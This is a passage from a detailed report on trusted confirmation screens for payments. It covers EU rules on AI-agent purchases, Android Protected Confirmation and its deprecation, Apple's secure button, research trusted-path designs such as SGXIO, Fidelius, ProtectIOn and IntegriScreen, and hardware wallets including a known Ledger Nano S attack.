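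The refund may indirectly affect confirmation screens, because a bank that pays for impersonation fraud has a reason to warn customers about it in its app. The app could state, for instance, that the bank never asks anyone to move money to keep it safe. The regulation will also extend the name check to all credit transfers, six months after the main rules apply.

Another provision will require phone makers to give payment providers fair access to the device features they need, subject to safeguards for the device's integrity. This could help banks use protected hardware in phones, but it does not require manufacturers to add a trusted display to phones that lack one.

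#### Purchases that an AI agent starts

Dynamic linking relies on a person being present to see the amount and payee. An AI agent that shops for a customer may choose both after the customer has stopped watching. Merchant-initiated transactions, such as subscription charges, may offer a way around this. The payee starts them under an earlier mandate from the customer, and they need strong authentication when the customer grants the mandate but not for each payment. In 2024, they made up 22 per cent of remote card payments made without strong authentication.

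Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that under the Council's text, a purchase that an agent makes at the customer's request does not count as merchant-initiated, so it can't skip strong authentication on that ground. The remaining option, on his reading, is a standing mandate to the merchant itself. This is one commentator's interpretation of a text that the Parliament had not yet approved, and no court or regulator has tested it.

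If he is right, a customer could give the landlord a mandate to collect the rent each month, and an agent would have nothing to approve. An instruction to find the cheapest train ticket under 100 euros is harder to handle this way. The customer can agree to a maximum amount in advance, but a code under Article 5 has to be specific to a payee, and the seller is unknown until the agent chooses one. Unless another exemption applies, the agent would have to return with the seller and price for the customer to approve.

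## Android Protected Confirmation and trusted screens on phones

Android Protected Confirmation is Google's attempt to restore the separate screen and button that banking apps had given up, but on a single phone. A program outside Android takes over the display and shows a short text, such as a payment order, and the phone signs that text only if the user approves it. Google introduced it with Android 9 in 2018. Few phones or apps supported it. Google's engineers marked it as deprecated in December 2023 but later withdrew the marking.

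### How trusted code takes over the screen

Most phones have ARM-based processors, which usually include TrustZone. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world, where the phone's trusted execution environment (TEE) runs. Every memory request carries a signal showing which world it came from, and the hardware blocks requests from the normal world for the secure world's memory, so even malware that controls Android's kernel can't read or change the TEE's memory.

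A phone's maker can protect other components in the same way, including the circuits that control the display and the touch surface, and can let them change hands while the phone is running. A trusted screen then works like this:

1. An app asks for a trusted screen, and the kernel executes a special instruction that switches the processor to the secure world.
2. The TEE takes control of the display and of the touch surface or a button. Android can no longer write to the screen or see the input.
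3. A trusted program draws the prompt in memory that Android can't reach.
4. The user's answer goes directly to the TEE.
5. The TEE clears the screen and any leftover input and returns the hardware to Android.

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, published a common interface for trusted screens, the Trusted User Interface, in 2013. A program in the trusted execution environment (TEE) specifies the text, the entry fields for input such as a PIN, and buttons such as OK and Cancel. The TEE displays the screen and returns the user's input to the program.

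The drawback for a bank is that only programs inside the TEE can use that interface, and the phone's maker decides which programs go in. *A UC analysis of Android Protected Confirmation* (Racouchot, Arapinis and colleagues, 2023) notes that some apps could benefit from the TEE but have no code there. Google's solution was a single general-purpose program in the TEE that displays text for any app that requests it.

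### Setting up the key

Protected Confirmation has two parts inside the TEE, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*. ConfirmationUI draws the prompt and collects the answer. KeyMint, which manages the phone's cryptographic keys, signs the approved text.

Before the first payment, the bank sends its app a random number called a challenge. The app has KeyMint create a key pair and mark the private key as requiring trusted confirmation. KeyMint will sign with that key only if ConfirmationUI confirms that the user approved the text. The private key never leaves the protected hardware, and the app sends the public key to the bank.

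The bank also needs to know that the key has this restriction, since malware could create an ordinary key and send that instead. Android's key attestation lets the bank check. The phone issues a certificate that contains the public key, the bank's challenge and a list of the key's properties, and signs it with an attestation key that the app can't use for anything else. Further certificates link the attestation key to a root certificate from Google. The bank checks every signature in the chain, makes sure the challenge is its own and looks for the trusted confirmation mark. The certificate also shows how recent the phone's security patches are and whether it started an unmodified version of Android, so the bank can refuse phones it considers unsafe.

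An easily overlooked check in Google's developer guide *Android Protected Confirmation* applies to RSA keys. The bank has to make sure that the key can't also encrypt or decrypt. Decrypting and signing are essentially the same calculation in RSA, so malware could otherwise ask KeyMint to "decrypt" a payment order and get a valid signature without any prompt.

### From the prompt to the signature

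The following happens for each payment:

1. The app sends the order to the bank, which returns a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The app passes Android the text to display and, as extra data that the user won't see, the bank's number.
3. ConfirmationUI draws the text. It ignores all input for at least a second, so that someone who was about to press a button for another reason doesn't approve the payment by accident.
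4. The user approves by pressing the power button twice, as Nok Nok's *Android Protected Confirmation and FIDO* (2018) describes it. Nok Nok, a maker of login software, was one of Google's launch partners.
5. ConfirmationUI combines the text and the extra data into one message and computes a confirmation token from it.
6. Android passes the message and the token to KeyMint, which checks the token and signs the message.
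7. The app sends the message and the signature to the bank.

Android's own code carries the token from ConfirmationUI to KeyMint, so the token has to be something that Android can't forge. The e Foundation, which develops a version of Android without Google's services, publishes a copy of the relevant definitions. The token is a message authentication code, like the ones that bank cards compute, over a fixed label followed by the message. The key for it is a 256-bit secret that only ConfirmationUI and KeyMint share. The message has exactly two fields, encoded in a compact binary format called CBOR:

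```
formattedMessage = {
  "prompt" : tstr,
  "extra" : bstr
}
```

The first field holds the displayed text and the second holds the extra data as raw bytes. No other fields may appear. A prompt of 60 characters with a 32-byte random number comes to 110 bytes in this format.

Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation*, which sets out the conditions for phone makers, limits the text, extra data and encoding to a total of 6,144 bytes. The phone also has to cancel the transaction if the text doesn't fit on the screen in full. Forty salaries with account numbers and amounts would take about 1,300 bytes, well under the limit, but would probably not fit on the screen, so a firm would have to approve them in several groups. The display rule can't stop a bank from showing only the total, as the German card readers did.

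### The rent payment on a compromised phone

Suppose the user enters the 250 euro rent payment in the bank's app, and malware with full control of Android changes it to 2,500 euros for a stranger. The bank returns its random number, and the app must supply the text for the trusted screen. The malware also controls the app, so it can choose that text.

| What the malware does | What the user sees | What the bank receives |
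| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes on the true order | 2,500 euros to the stranger | A valid approval, if the user confirms |
| Passes on the original order | 250 euros to the landlord | A valid signature on a text that doesn't match the order |
| Draws its own copy of the prompt in Android | Anything it likes | No signature |

The malware's attack most likely to succeed is the one in the second row, which also defeated the German savings banks' apps. Here the signature covers the displayed text, so the bank can detect the change if it checks that text. The message also carries the correct random number, and possibly a copy of the 2,500 euro order that the malware has placed in the extra data. A bank that checked only these would pay the thief. Google warns that the displayed text is the only part of the message that the user confirmed. Its technical reference, *ConfirmationPrompt*, recommends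 that the bank generate the expected text with the same code as the app and compare it with the displayed text.

The bank also has to choose the prompt's text carefully. The example in Google's guide names the sender, the receiver and the amount, but not the account number. If the bank took the receiver's name from the order without checking it, malware could keep the landlord's name and replace the account number, and the prompt would look right apart from the amount. The text would be safer if it included the account number, or a name that the bank had checked against the account.

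Like any trusted display, the Android Protected Confirmation screen does not protect a user who believes a false excuse for the request or doesn't read the screen. Danisevskis (2018), a Google security engineer, therefore overstated its protection when he announced the feature in *Android Protected Confirmation*, writing that neither malware nor a compromised operating system can "fool the user into authorizing anything".

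Google doesn't guarantee that the prompt is confidential. The text passes through Android on its way to the TEE and again when it returns in the signed message, so malware can read it at either point. A bank can use the screen to show a payment order but shouldn't use it to deliver a login code.

### What the hardware has to guarantee

Phone makers may offer Protected Confirmation only if it stays safe when an attacker controls the kernel. Android's strictest condition is that no component under the kernel's control may be able to change the voltage on the wire to a physical confirmation button. The processor detects a press as a change in that voltage, and in many phones other components connect to the same wire, such as the chip that manages the battery and power supply. If the kernel could make one of them change the voltage, the TEE would register a press that nobody had made.

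Phone makers may use on-screen buttons instead of physical ones, but the TEE then has to reset the touch controller when it takes over, in case Android has left it in a misleading state. All the components involved must run trusted firmware, including the display panel, which could otherwise hide the text.

Other conditions prevent an attacker from misleading the user without altering the prompt itself. The screen must not rotate, because compromised software could use rotation to move the buttons or distort the text. No notification may cover the prompt, and an incoming phone call that interrupts it cancels the request. Other displays connected to the phone must normally be blank. Screen-sharing software must not be able to show the prompt or answer it, so a fraudster with remote access can't press the button for the victim.

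Google's reference adds that the prompt may be unavailable while accessibility services are running, so people who rely on a screen reader may be unable to use it. Some malware already persuades victims to grant it accessibility permissions, and it could perhaps use them to block the prompt. The bank would then have to either refuse the customer or accept a weaker approval.

### Insulin pumps and a Swiss bank

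Google's Pixel 3 and Pixel 3 XL, released in October 2018, were the first phones to support the feature. Danisevskis listed companies that planned to use it. Royal Bank of Canada wanted it for transfers between individuals, and Duo Security, Nok Nok Labs and ProxToMe wanted it for login. Insulet and Bigfoot Biomedical, which make diabetes equipment, planned to use it to control medical devices.

Insulet adapted the control system for its wearable insulin pump so that the user confirmed the dose on the trusted screen. Because a wrong dose can kill, patients were using a separate, expensive controller, which an ordinary phone with a trusted screen might have replaced. Insulet demonstrated this in a test environment, and US regulators had not cleared the pump for use with the Pixel 3.

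The most serious banking trial was a Swiss project with UBS among its partners and funding from Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency. Bern University of Applied Sciences' *Hardware Protected Confirmation* lists these backers and planned dates of August 2022 to January 2024. Alain Hiltgen of UBS, who had proposed in 2011 that banks ask customers to confirm payments less often, co-headed the project. The researchers first released a demonstration app that worked only on the Pixel 3 and later models, according to the university's *More Security for Mobil Transactions*.

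The next stage was a pilot in the UBS Access app for customers with a Pixel 6 or 7. According to Google's *Secure mobile payment transactions enabled by Android Protected Confirmation* (April 2023), the signing key would be in StrongBox, a certified security chip protected against physical attack. Google also said there that phone makers were increasingly interested and that it looked forward to forming an industry alliance. Slides from Bern University of Applied Sciences (2024) called for an international standard that did not depend on one company's technology.

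### The deprecation and its reversal

Eight months after the company's post about the alliance, Google engineers submitted two changes to Android's code that marked Protected Confirmation as deprecated, which tells developers to stop relying on it. Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024), a January news agency report, dates the changes to December 2023. It cites the Android analyst Mishaal Rahman, who said that only Pixel phones supported the feature and that Google was still discussing its final removal.

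The Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation* and Johnson's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* give the same reasons for deprecating the feature. The interface needed a lot of device-specific code in the TEE, which was expensive for phone makers to maintain. Google could not supply a shared or reference implementation. App developers had not adopted the feature because Android had more widespread ways to check a user's intent, which the engineers conceded were less secure.

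Android publishes common code for the confirmation program, and the Android Open Source Project's *Secure UI Architecture* says that this code provides most of the required functions. But it includes neither a secure display nor secure input. Its input component, NotSoSecureInput, uses a constant where the protocol needs a fresh random number. Each phone maker had to build the secure display and input, the hardest and most security-critical part, for its own screen, touch controller and buttons.

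These reasons reinforced one another. A bank could not replace its existing method with one that worked only on Pixels, so it would have had to run a second system for a small share of its customers. Without popular apps that used the feature, other phone makers had little reason to pay to support it. European payment law might have changed this, but it did not require a trusted screen.

The deprecation did not last. Bires undid Johnson's change in *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, and OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation"* records the reversal of the other change. Both give the reason as "fix inadvertent partial deprecation", which suggests that Google made a mistake in carrying out the deprecation. Neither withdraws the reasons for deprecating the feature. Google's developer reference, last updated in February 2026, does not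 mark the feature as deprecated, and neither did its guide in November 2026. An app still has to check whether each phone supports the feature, so a bank's customers may not have it even though it is documented.

### What Android offers instead

The engineers recommended authentication-bound keys as a partial replacement. KeyMint uses such a key only after the user has unlocked it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Banks can use these keys on far more phones, and attestation works for them too. But they lack the trusted display, so an app can show the user one order and get a signature on another, as today's banking apps can.

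Google's engineers also said in 2023 that they were exploring alternatives that phone makers could afford. Google does not appear to have announced one by late 2026. The most likely technical basis is the protected virtual machine, which Android already supports on some phones. A small program called a hypervisor runs beneath the Android kernel and prevents the kernel from accessing the virtual machine's memory. VPN Central's *Google Adds New AI-Powered Android Protections Against Scams, Malware, and Theft* reports that Android 17 was to use this technology in AISeal, a feature that isolates AI processing of sensitive data. AISeal protects the data from the rest of the phone but doesn't show the user anything.

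A confirmation screen in a protected virtual machine could be cheaper than one in the TEE, because makers could share the program that lays out the text and checks the answer. But the hypervisor would still have to give the virtual machine sole control of the display and input, and the drivers for these differ between models. Google said this part was too expensive in the TEE.

Some of Google's current work on bank fraud targets deception instead. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a feature that checks with a participating bank's app whether a call that seems to come from the bank is genuine, and ends the call if it isn't. Because much European transfer fraud involves manipulating the payer, this feature may prevent more losses than a trusted screen would, but it doesn't protect a user whose phone has been infected.

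### Apple's protected button

On iPhones, Apple protects the button that confirms a payment, but the operating system still controls the screen. On models with Face ID, the user approves an Apple Pay purchase by double-clicking the side button, which is physically connected to the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips. Apple calls this secure intent. Software on the iPhone can't imitate the double-click, even if it controls the kernel.

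iOS draws the window that shows the payment details, so malware that controlled iOS could falsify them even though the double-click would still be genuine.

| Mechanism | Who draws the details | What malware in the kernel can't do | What the user's approval covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected Confirmation | The TEE | Alter the text or press the button | The text on the screen |
| Android authentication-bound key | Android or the app | Supply a fingerprint, though it may be able to record a PIN | Whatever data the app submits |
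| Apple secure intent | iOS | Press the button | The payment that iOS submits |

Apple's choice avoids most of the difficulties that Google's engineers complained about, because a wire needs no text layout or display driver in the trusted code. Apple also designs both the phone and the chip, so it needed to solve the problem only for its own models. Secure intent stops malware from making purchases while the owner is asleep, but not from changing a purchase that the owner is making, as in the rent example. However, malware that can take over an iPhone's kernel is rare and expensive.

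### Whether a trusted screen makes the phone less safe

Critics of trusted screens can argue against adding more code to the TEE, which already protects the phone's storage keys, fingerprint checks and payment apps. A program that draws text has to handle fonts, languages and display hardware, and an attacker who controls Android can send it any text. A mistake in that program might give the attacker access to everything else in the TEE.

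Researchers have found enough faults in phone TEEs to make this a serious concern. Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020) reviewed systems from five suppliers, including Qualcomm and Huawei, and found critical vulnerabilities and missing protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years. In 2017 Gal Beniamini of Google's Project Zero showed that on many phones an attacker could load an old version of a trusted program and exploit a fault that the maker had already fixed. Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool showed in *Trust Dies in Darkness* (2022) how an attacker who controlled Android on several generations of Samsung Galaxy phones could extract keys that the TEE was supposed to protect. They estimated that Samsung had sold about 100 million such phones. Samsung issued patches after they reported the faults.

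Beniamini's examples and the Samsung attack show that TEE code is often faulty, but none of them involved a confirmation screen, so they don't show that trusted screens are especially faulty. A trusted screen also makes the rent payment safer, because malware that controls Android then has to break into the TEE as well to falsify it. The risk from adding the screen is to the other secrets stored in the TEE, and it affects everyone who owns the phone, including those whose bank never uses the feature.

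Google's complaint about maintenance strengthens the objection, because makers are slow to fix faults in code they can't afford to maintain. Keeping the key in a separate chip helps only in part, since even if an attacker in the TEE couldn't copy the key from StrongBox, they could presumably create a false confirmation token and have StrongBox sign it. Running the confirmation program in a protected virtual machine might be better, because a fault in the program would not directly expose the keys in the TEE.

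A break in the TEE would also mislead the bank, which would receive a valid signature and an attestation that the user had confirmed the payment on a trusted screen, when no such screen had appeared. People have extracted attestation keys from phones and shared them online. Google publishes a list of revoked certificates that a bank can check, but until Google learned of a leak, the bank would have seemingly excellent evidence that the customer had approved the 2,500 euros, and the customer would have to dispute it.

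## Secure paths between processor enclaves and the screen and keyboard

An enclave is a protected region of memory and code inside an ordinary program. Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), reached PCs in October 2015. The processor stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing the enclave's contents, and it can attest to a bank which code is running there. SGX does not protect the path between the enclave and the user. The operating system still runs the keyboard and graphics drivers, so malware that controls the operating system can forge keyboard input and falsify what appears on the screen.

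Suppose the bank's payment program runs in an enclave on the user's laptop. The user enters a rent payment of 250 euros to the landlord, but the malware passes the enclave an order for 2,500 euros to a stranger. The enclave produces a correct image of that order but has to display it through the operating system, which shows 250 euros instead. The user approves, and the bank receives a valid signature with an attestation that the right program made it.

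On phones, TrustZone can give trusted code control of the screen, but SGX has no equivalent. Weiser and Werner (2017) point out in *SGXIO* that SGX suits cloud computing, where a customer distrusts the server's owner, and copy protection, where a film studio distrusts the viewer. In both cases the person at the machine is a possible attacker. Intel did have a protected video path to the screen and an application that used it to get a one-time PIN from the user, but both depended on proprietary Intel code that outsiders could not easily examine or reuse.

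Protecting the keyboard alone does not help much. A device called IntegriKey sat on the keyboard cable and signed what the user typed, so that the server could compare it with what the browser submitted. *ProtectIOn* (Dhar, Ulqinaku et al., 2020) describes a way around it. If the user types 250 for a rent payment, malware can leave the last zero off the screen, so the user sees 25 and types another zero. IntegriKey then signs 2,500 because the user did type every digit.

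### Hypervisors that take over the devices

A hypervisor can control which memory and devices the operating system uses. In *Building Verifiable Trusted Path on Commodity x86 Computers* (2012), Zhou, Gligor, Newsome and McCune used a small hypervisor to reserve a device, such as the keyboard, for a trusted program. The operating system still controls the other devices, which malware can use to interfere. It could give another device an address range that overlaps the keyboard's, have a device write directly into the trusted program's memory, or forge the signals sent to the processor when a key is pressed. The hypervisor has to block each of these attacks.

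The screen is harder to reserve than the keyboard because many programs draw on it through the same graphics processor (GPU). Yu, Gligor and Zhou (2015), in *Trusted Display on Untrusted Commodity Platforms*, explain why earlier designs failed on modern GPUs. Virtual machines that share a GPU tend to share its memory addresses too, without enough hardware protection between them, so one program's drawing commands might read or overwrite another's window. Their service protects a sensitive application's output from a compromised operating system by separating the application's part of the GPU from the rest. Carnegie Mellon University received a US patent on the approach, *Method and Apparatus for Trusted Display on Untrusted Computing Platforms*, in December 2021. No computer maker appears to have adopted it.

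Weiser and Werner's design, SGXIO, combines a hypervisor with enclaves. The payment program runs in one enclave, and the keyboard and screen drivers run in others that the hypervisor protects. The drivers encrypt the user's input before it passes through the operating system. They recommend seL4 as the hypervisor. seL4 is a kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, and its developers have proved mathematically that it works as specified.

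The enclaves need to know that the genuine hypervisor is running. The computer's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, keeps a record of the software loaded at startup, and a special enclave checks that record. Weiser and Werner had to deal with two attacks on this check:

- Malware could replace the hypervisor and forward the check to a TPM in another computer, which would give a good answer. The enclave therefore has to know in advance which TPM belongs to its own computer.
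- Malware could run a second copy of the genuine keyboard driver and connect the payment program to it. The copy has the right code, so it passes SGX's attestation, but the malware supplies its keystrokes. SGXIO's hypervisor hides the TPM from the operating system, so the copy can't obtain approval.

The second attack exposes a limit of attestation. The bank can verify which code is running, but that code will accept input from either a real keyboard or malware.

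The user recognises SGXIO's protected screen by a secret agreed in advance, which the payment program displays. The secret resembles the bank pictures in the 2007 experiment, where almost nobody acted when the pictures were missing. Weiser and Werner reported no speed measurements.

### Fidelius and its two cable devices

*Fidelius* (Eskandarian, Cogan and colleagues, 2018) avoids the hypervisor by putting one small device on the keyboard cable and another on the monitor cable, both built from Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers. The keyboard device encrypts each keystroke for an enclave that works with the browser. The enclave sends back an encrypted picture of the completed fields. The display device decrypts the picture and draws it over the video signal after the signal has left the computer, so malware that takes a screenshot can't see what the user typed.

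The main aim was to keep passwords and card numbers secret. Because the timing of keystrokes can reveal what someone is typing, the keyboard device sends encrypted messages at a constant rate and fills the gaps with dummy messages. Malware could also switch off the protection for an instant to capture a few letters, so the devices wait briefly before leaving protected mode to give the user time to notice.

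To notice tampering, the user has to watch a light on each device and a strip at the bottom of the screen that malware can't draw on. The strip names the website and the field that the user is filling in. If malware swaps the "username" and "password" labels, the strip still shows the correct one, but the user has to look down to see it.

Dhar and colleagues, who proposed a rival design, argue that this demands too much attention. They also found a flaw that does not depend on the user's attention. Fidelius doesn't protect the mouse, so malware can click the submit button while the user is still typing. The rent payment might go through as 25 euros instead of 250, but an incomplete setting sent to an industrial controller could do real damage.

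Fidelius took 201.8 milliseconds to show a typed character, not counting the time to send data between the computer and the devices. Nearly all the delay came from the improvised display hardware; the keyboard part took only about 11 milliseconds. Protecting a page added 35.3 milliseconds to its load time, excluding attestation.

### The rent payment through ProtectIOn

ProtectIOn uses a single device, the IOHub, instead of enclaves. The IOHub sits between the computer and the monitor, keyboard and mouse. For example, a bank could send the user an IOHub with the bank's certificate and a signing key already installed.

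1. The user opens the payment page. The bank's server adds a random number to the payment form, signs the form and sends it to the browser.
2. A script on the page encodes the form's fields, labels and buttons as a QR code and displays it on the page.
3. The IOHub finds the QR code in the video signal and checks the bank's signature. If malware has changed a label, the check fails and the IOHub draws nothing.
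4. The IOHub draws the form over the QR code, so the user sees only the form.
5. The user moves the pointer onto the form. The IOHub darkens the rest of the screen and stops passing keystrokes and mouse movements to the computer.
6. The user types the landlord's account number and 250. The IOHub draws each character on the form itself.
7. The user clicks OK, and the IOHub signs the values.
8. The IOHub has no network connection, so it sends the signed data to the page as simulated keystrokes, and the script forwards it to the bank.
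9. The bank checks the signature and the random number, then accepts the order for 250 euros to the landlord.

If the malware changes the order to 2,500 euros at step 8, the signature no longer matches. If it resends the original order, the bank recognises the repeated random number. The malware could draw a fake form and darken the screen around it, but the IOHub will not sign anything typed there.

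With a card reader, the user checks an order that the computer has already prepared. With ProtectIOn, the user enters the payment only once, on a form the malware can't touch, so there is no second screen that the user might approve without reading. The rest of the screen darkens automatically, so the user doesn't have to remember to look for a sign. Dhar and colleagues did not test this with users. They relied on an earlier study of clickjacking, in which attackers trick people into clicking on something disguised. In that study, darkening the rest of the screen worked 98 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent with no protection.

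The fake form could still collect passwords, so ProtectIOn adds a secure attention key for entering confidential data. The user must remember to press a combination such as Ctrl+Alt+Del before typing, and the IOHub intercepts it and highlights the genuine form.

#### What the malware can still do

As with any trusted display, malware can alter the landlord's account number in an e-mail before the user copies it. Copying is also awkward because the darkened screen hides the e-mail while the pointer is on the form, and the user presumably can't paste the number, since the computer controls the clipboard. People would probably write it down or read it from their phones.

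Malware can also discard the signed order and display a false confirmation, unless the bank sends its confirmation as a protected form.

ProtectIOn lets a bank's server detect whether an IOHub is present and fall back to an ordinary page if it isn't. Because malware can block that detection, the protection holds only if the bank keeps a record of which customers have the device and refuses unsigned payments from them.

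The prototype delayed each video frame by about 22 milliseconds and each keystroke by 0.17 milliseconds, though its video board could handle only 25 frames a second at full HD. The parts cost about 140 dollars. The prototype had about 6,300 lines of its own code and ran on a small version of Linux with another 122,000. That is far fewer than the 25 million lines in the Chromium browser, but the IOHub is still a small computer that processes whatever images the malware sends it, and a bug there could undo the protection. Dhar and colleagues left hardening it to others.

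### A phone that watches the screen

*IntegriScreen* (Sluganovic, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) points a phone's camera at the computer's screen, without altering the computer's cables. The user fills in the form as usual while an app on the phone reads the values from the screen. The browser and the phone both send the values to the server, which accepts the order only if they match. If malware shows 250 euros but submits 2,500, the server rejects the payment.

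Malware could respond by changing the account number on the screen while the user is typing the amount. The phone therefore monitors the screen continuously and allows changes only in the field that the page highlights as active. It also compares the form's labels and layout with a description from the server. In a hospital, for example, malware might relabel a field from decilitres to millilitres so that a doctor enters the wrong dose. Retyping the figure on a separate code-generating device would not reveal that change.

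The IntegriScreen prototype detected more than 98 per cent of the attacks in tests on three phones, and the 15 people in a user study caught most of the rest. An attacker might try many times, so the missed attacks would matter if people were less alert at home than in a study. The user also has to stand the phone in front of the screen for every payment, and the phone must be free of malware. A user with a clean phone could instead approve the payment on it, as many banks now ask customers to do. IntegriScreen's advantage is that the phone does the comparing for the user, which would help most with long forms.

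| Design | What must be free of malware | Extra hardware | How the user recognises the protected area | Result of tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGXIO | Hypervisor, drivers and payment enclave | None | A secret on the screen | None reported |
| Fidelius | Enclave and both cable devices | Two cable devices | Two lights and a strip on the screen | 201.8 ms from key press to screen |
| ProtectIOn | The IOHub | The IOHub | The rest of the screen darkens, with an attention key for secrets | About 22 ms per video frame |
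| IntegriScreen | The phone | A phone on a stand | No protected area | Over 98% of attacks detected |

### Why none of them shipped widely

Banks and customers have to adopt these designs together, because websites must mark up and sign their forms and users need a device or a new hypervisor. Microsoft ran into a similar problem in the early 2000s with a project for a protected environment in Windows, first called Palladium. It scaled the project back in 2005. Eskandarian and colleagues presume that adapting applications was too difficult. They tried to make adoption easier by having websites add only a few attributes to their existing pages.

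A mass-produced IOHub would cost less than the 140-dollar prototype, but banks already had card readers that performed most of the same functions with a much simpler screen. The hypervisor designs add no hardware cost, but their makers have to support every model of GPU and keyboard connection. Dhar and colleagues say the formally verified hypervisors offer too few features for ordinary users.

Attacks on SGX further weakened the designs that relied on it. Foreshadow, published in 2018, extracted an enclave's secrets and the processor's attestation keys. With such a key, malware could convince a bank that a genuine enclave had handled a payment. Eskandarian and colleagues acknowledged that SGX was not then secure enough for Fidelius, but they expected Intel's updates to fix it.

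Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation of Core chips, but kept it in its Xeon server line. SGXIO and Fidelius therefore can't run as designed on a new consumer laptop. But the removal of SGX can't be the main reason banks didn't adopt these systems, because they didn't adopt ProtectIOn or IntegriScreen either, and those never needed SGX. A more likely reason is that banks were already moving approvals to phone apps, which needed no extra hardware.

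### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Processor makers have since focused more on confidential virtual machines, which protect a customer's whole virtual machine from the cloud company that runs the server. These machines also need to use devices safely. *CoVE* (2023), a design for processors based on the open RISC-V standard, lists the dangers, such as devices with false identities, tampered firmware and eavesdropping on the link. The virtual machine must confirm that a device is authentic before the hardware protects their connection. An industry protocol called TDISP then controls which parts of the device the virtual machine can trust.

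Nvidia's data-centre GPUs offer a related protection that lets a customer run an AI model without the cloud company seeing the data. Neither these GPUs nor confidential virtual machines give the user a trusted display. A data-centre GPU such as the H100 has no monitor socket, and the customer sees the results on an ordinary laptop. Even if a payment program in a confidential virtual machine correctly prepared an order for 2,500 euros, malware on the laptop could still show the amount as 250.

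The same techniques could in principle let a trusted program on a laptop authenticate a graphics card and encrypt the data it sends to the card. The card would still have to isolate that program's window from the others, and the user would need a protected keyboard and a way to recognise the window. No processor or GPU maker appears to have announced such a product by late 2026.

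## Hardware wallets and their screens

A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the private keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. It shows each transfer on its own screen and signs it only after the owner presses a button. Few people used the cable devices and hypervisors that researchers designed for bank payments, but hardware wallets sold widely. Krebs on Security (2018), a news site, reported that the French company Ledger had sold more than a million of its Nano S wallets by March 2018.

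### Why the device has the last check

When a user pays the rent through a bank, the bank can hold the payment, notice that the name doesn't match the account, or refund the money later. A cryptocurrency transfer has no bank to do this. The network checks that the signature is valid and that the sender has enough money, then carries out the transfer. Qin and Duan (2026) point out in *What I Sign Is Not What I See* that a single uninformed signature can lose money permanently, because nobody can reverse the transfer.

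Wallet makers also assume that malware may control the computer that prepares the transfer, so keeping the keys off the computer is not enough. Ledger's first device, the HW.1 of 2014, held the keys in a smartcard chip but had no screen or buttons. Rashid (2018), in *breaking ledger security model*, calls that design dangerous to use. Malware couldn't copy the keys, but the owner had no way to see what the device was signing.

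### From unsigned transaction to signature

Suppose the landlord accepts ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and the user wants to send the equivalent of 250 euros. *EthClipper* (Ivanov and Yan, 2021) describes a sequence that is much the same on all the popular devices.

1. Wallet software on the laptop prepares an unsigned transaction. It contains the landlord's address, the amount, a limit on the network's fee and a serial number that prevents anyone from repeating the transfer.
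2. The software sends the transaction to the device, usually over a USB cable.
3. The device reads the address, amount and fee from the data and shows them on its screen.
4. The user compares them with what they meant to send and presses the button.
5. The device signs the whole transaction with the private key and returns only the signature.
6. The software sends the transaction and the signature to the network.

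If malware changes the transfer order at the first step, the screen shows 2,500 euros' worth of ether and a stranger's address. If malware changes it after the fifth step, the signature no longer matches and the network rejects the transfer. The binding therefore covers every detail, provided the screen shows what the device signs.

A signature from a hardware wallet looks the same as one that malware made with a stolen key, and the network receives no attestation that would distinguish them. Makers use attestation for buyers instead, with software on the buyer's computer checking that the device contains a genuine chip.

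### Which chip draws the screen

Many hardware wallets contain a secure element, a chip designed to resist physical attack, like the one on a bank card. Secure elements have traditionally been poorly suited to other tasks. The one in the Nano S could not run a display or a USB connection, so Ledger added an ordinary microcontroller to do both and to read the buttons. Other designs divide the work differently.

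| Design | Examples | Where the key is | Chip that signs | Chip that runs the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One general-purpose chip | Trezor One, Trezor Model T | General-purpose chip | General-purpose chip | General-purpose chip |
| Secure element behind a general-purpose chip | Ledger Nano S | Secure element | Secure element | General-purpose chip |
| Secure element as a safe | Trezor Safe 3 and Safe 5 | Encrypted until the secure element accepts the PIN | General-purpose chip | General-purpose chip |
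| Secure element that runs the screen | Ledger Stax and Flex, according to Ledger | Secure element | Secure element | Secure element |

In the Nano S, the secure element signs the order for 2,500 euros but relies on a general-purpose chip to display the text and report the button press. An attacker who controls that chip can show 250 euros instead, or report a press that never happened. The bank's enclave had the same problem because the operating system controlled the screen.

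In a wallet with a single chip, or one whose secure element is used only for storage, the same chip signs the transaction and draws the screen, so no second chip can misreport the transaction. But an attacker who takes over that chip controls both the screen and the signature.

A secure element that runs the screen and touch surface itself closes the gap without giving up physical protection. But this puts more code in the chip that guards the keys, and critics can make the same objection to trusted screens in phones. Outsiders may also find the code hard to check. Rashid could not find a public datasheet for the Nano S's secure element, and the software in the Trezor Safe 3's secure element is closed.

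### Recovery words chosen by the attacker

Ledger knew that an attacker might replace the software on the Nano S's general-purpose chip, so at each startup the secure element requested a complete copy of that chip's software and checked Ledger's signature on it. Rashid, a 15-year-old in Britain, found that a modified chip could run his code and still return a correct copy of the official software. Ledger's authenticity test then reported that the device was genuine.

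Rashid used this to attack the setup process. A new wallet generates 24 recovery words, which the owner writes down as a backup, and derives all its keys from them. Rashid's modified Nano S produced words he had fixed beforehand. To make the demonstration obvious, he made the first 23 words "abandon". A real attacker would use words that looked random, wait for the buyer to deposit money and then take it.

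The attacker must handle the device before the buyer sets it up, but doesn't need malware on the buyer's computer. Ledger had made this attack easier by telling customers that the authenticity check removed the need for tamper-resistant packaging. Its chief technology officer had said that buying a Ledger wallet on eBay was safe.

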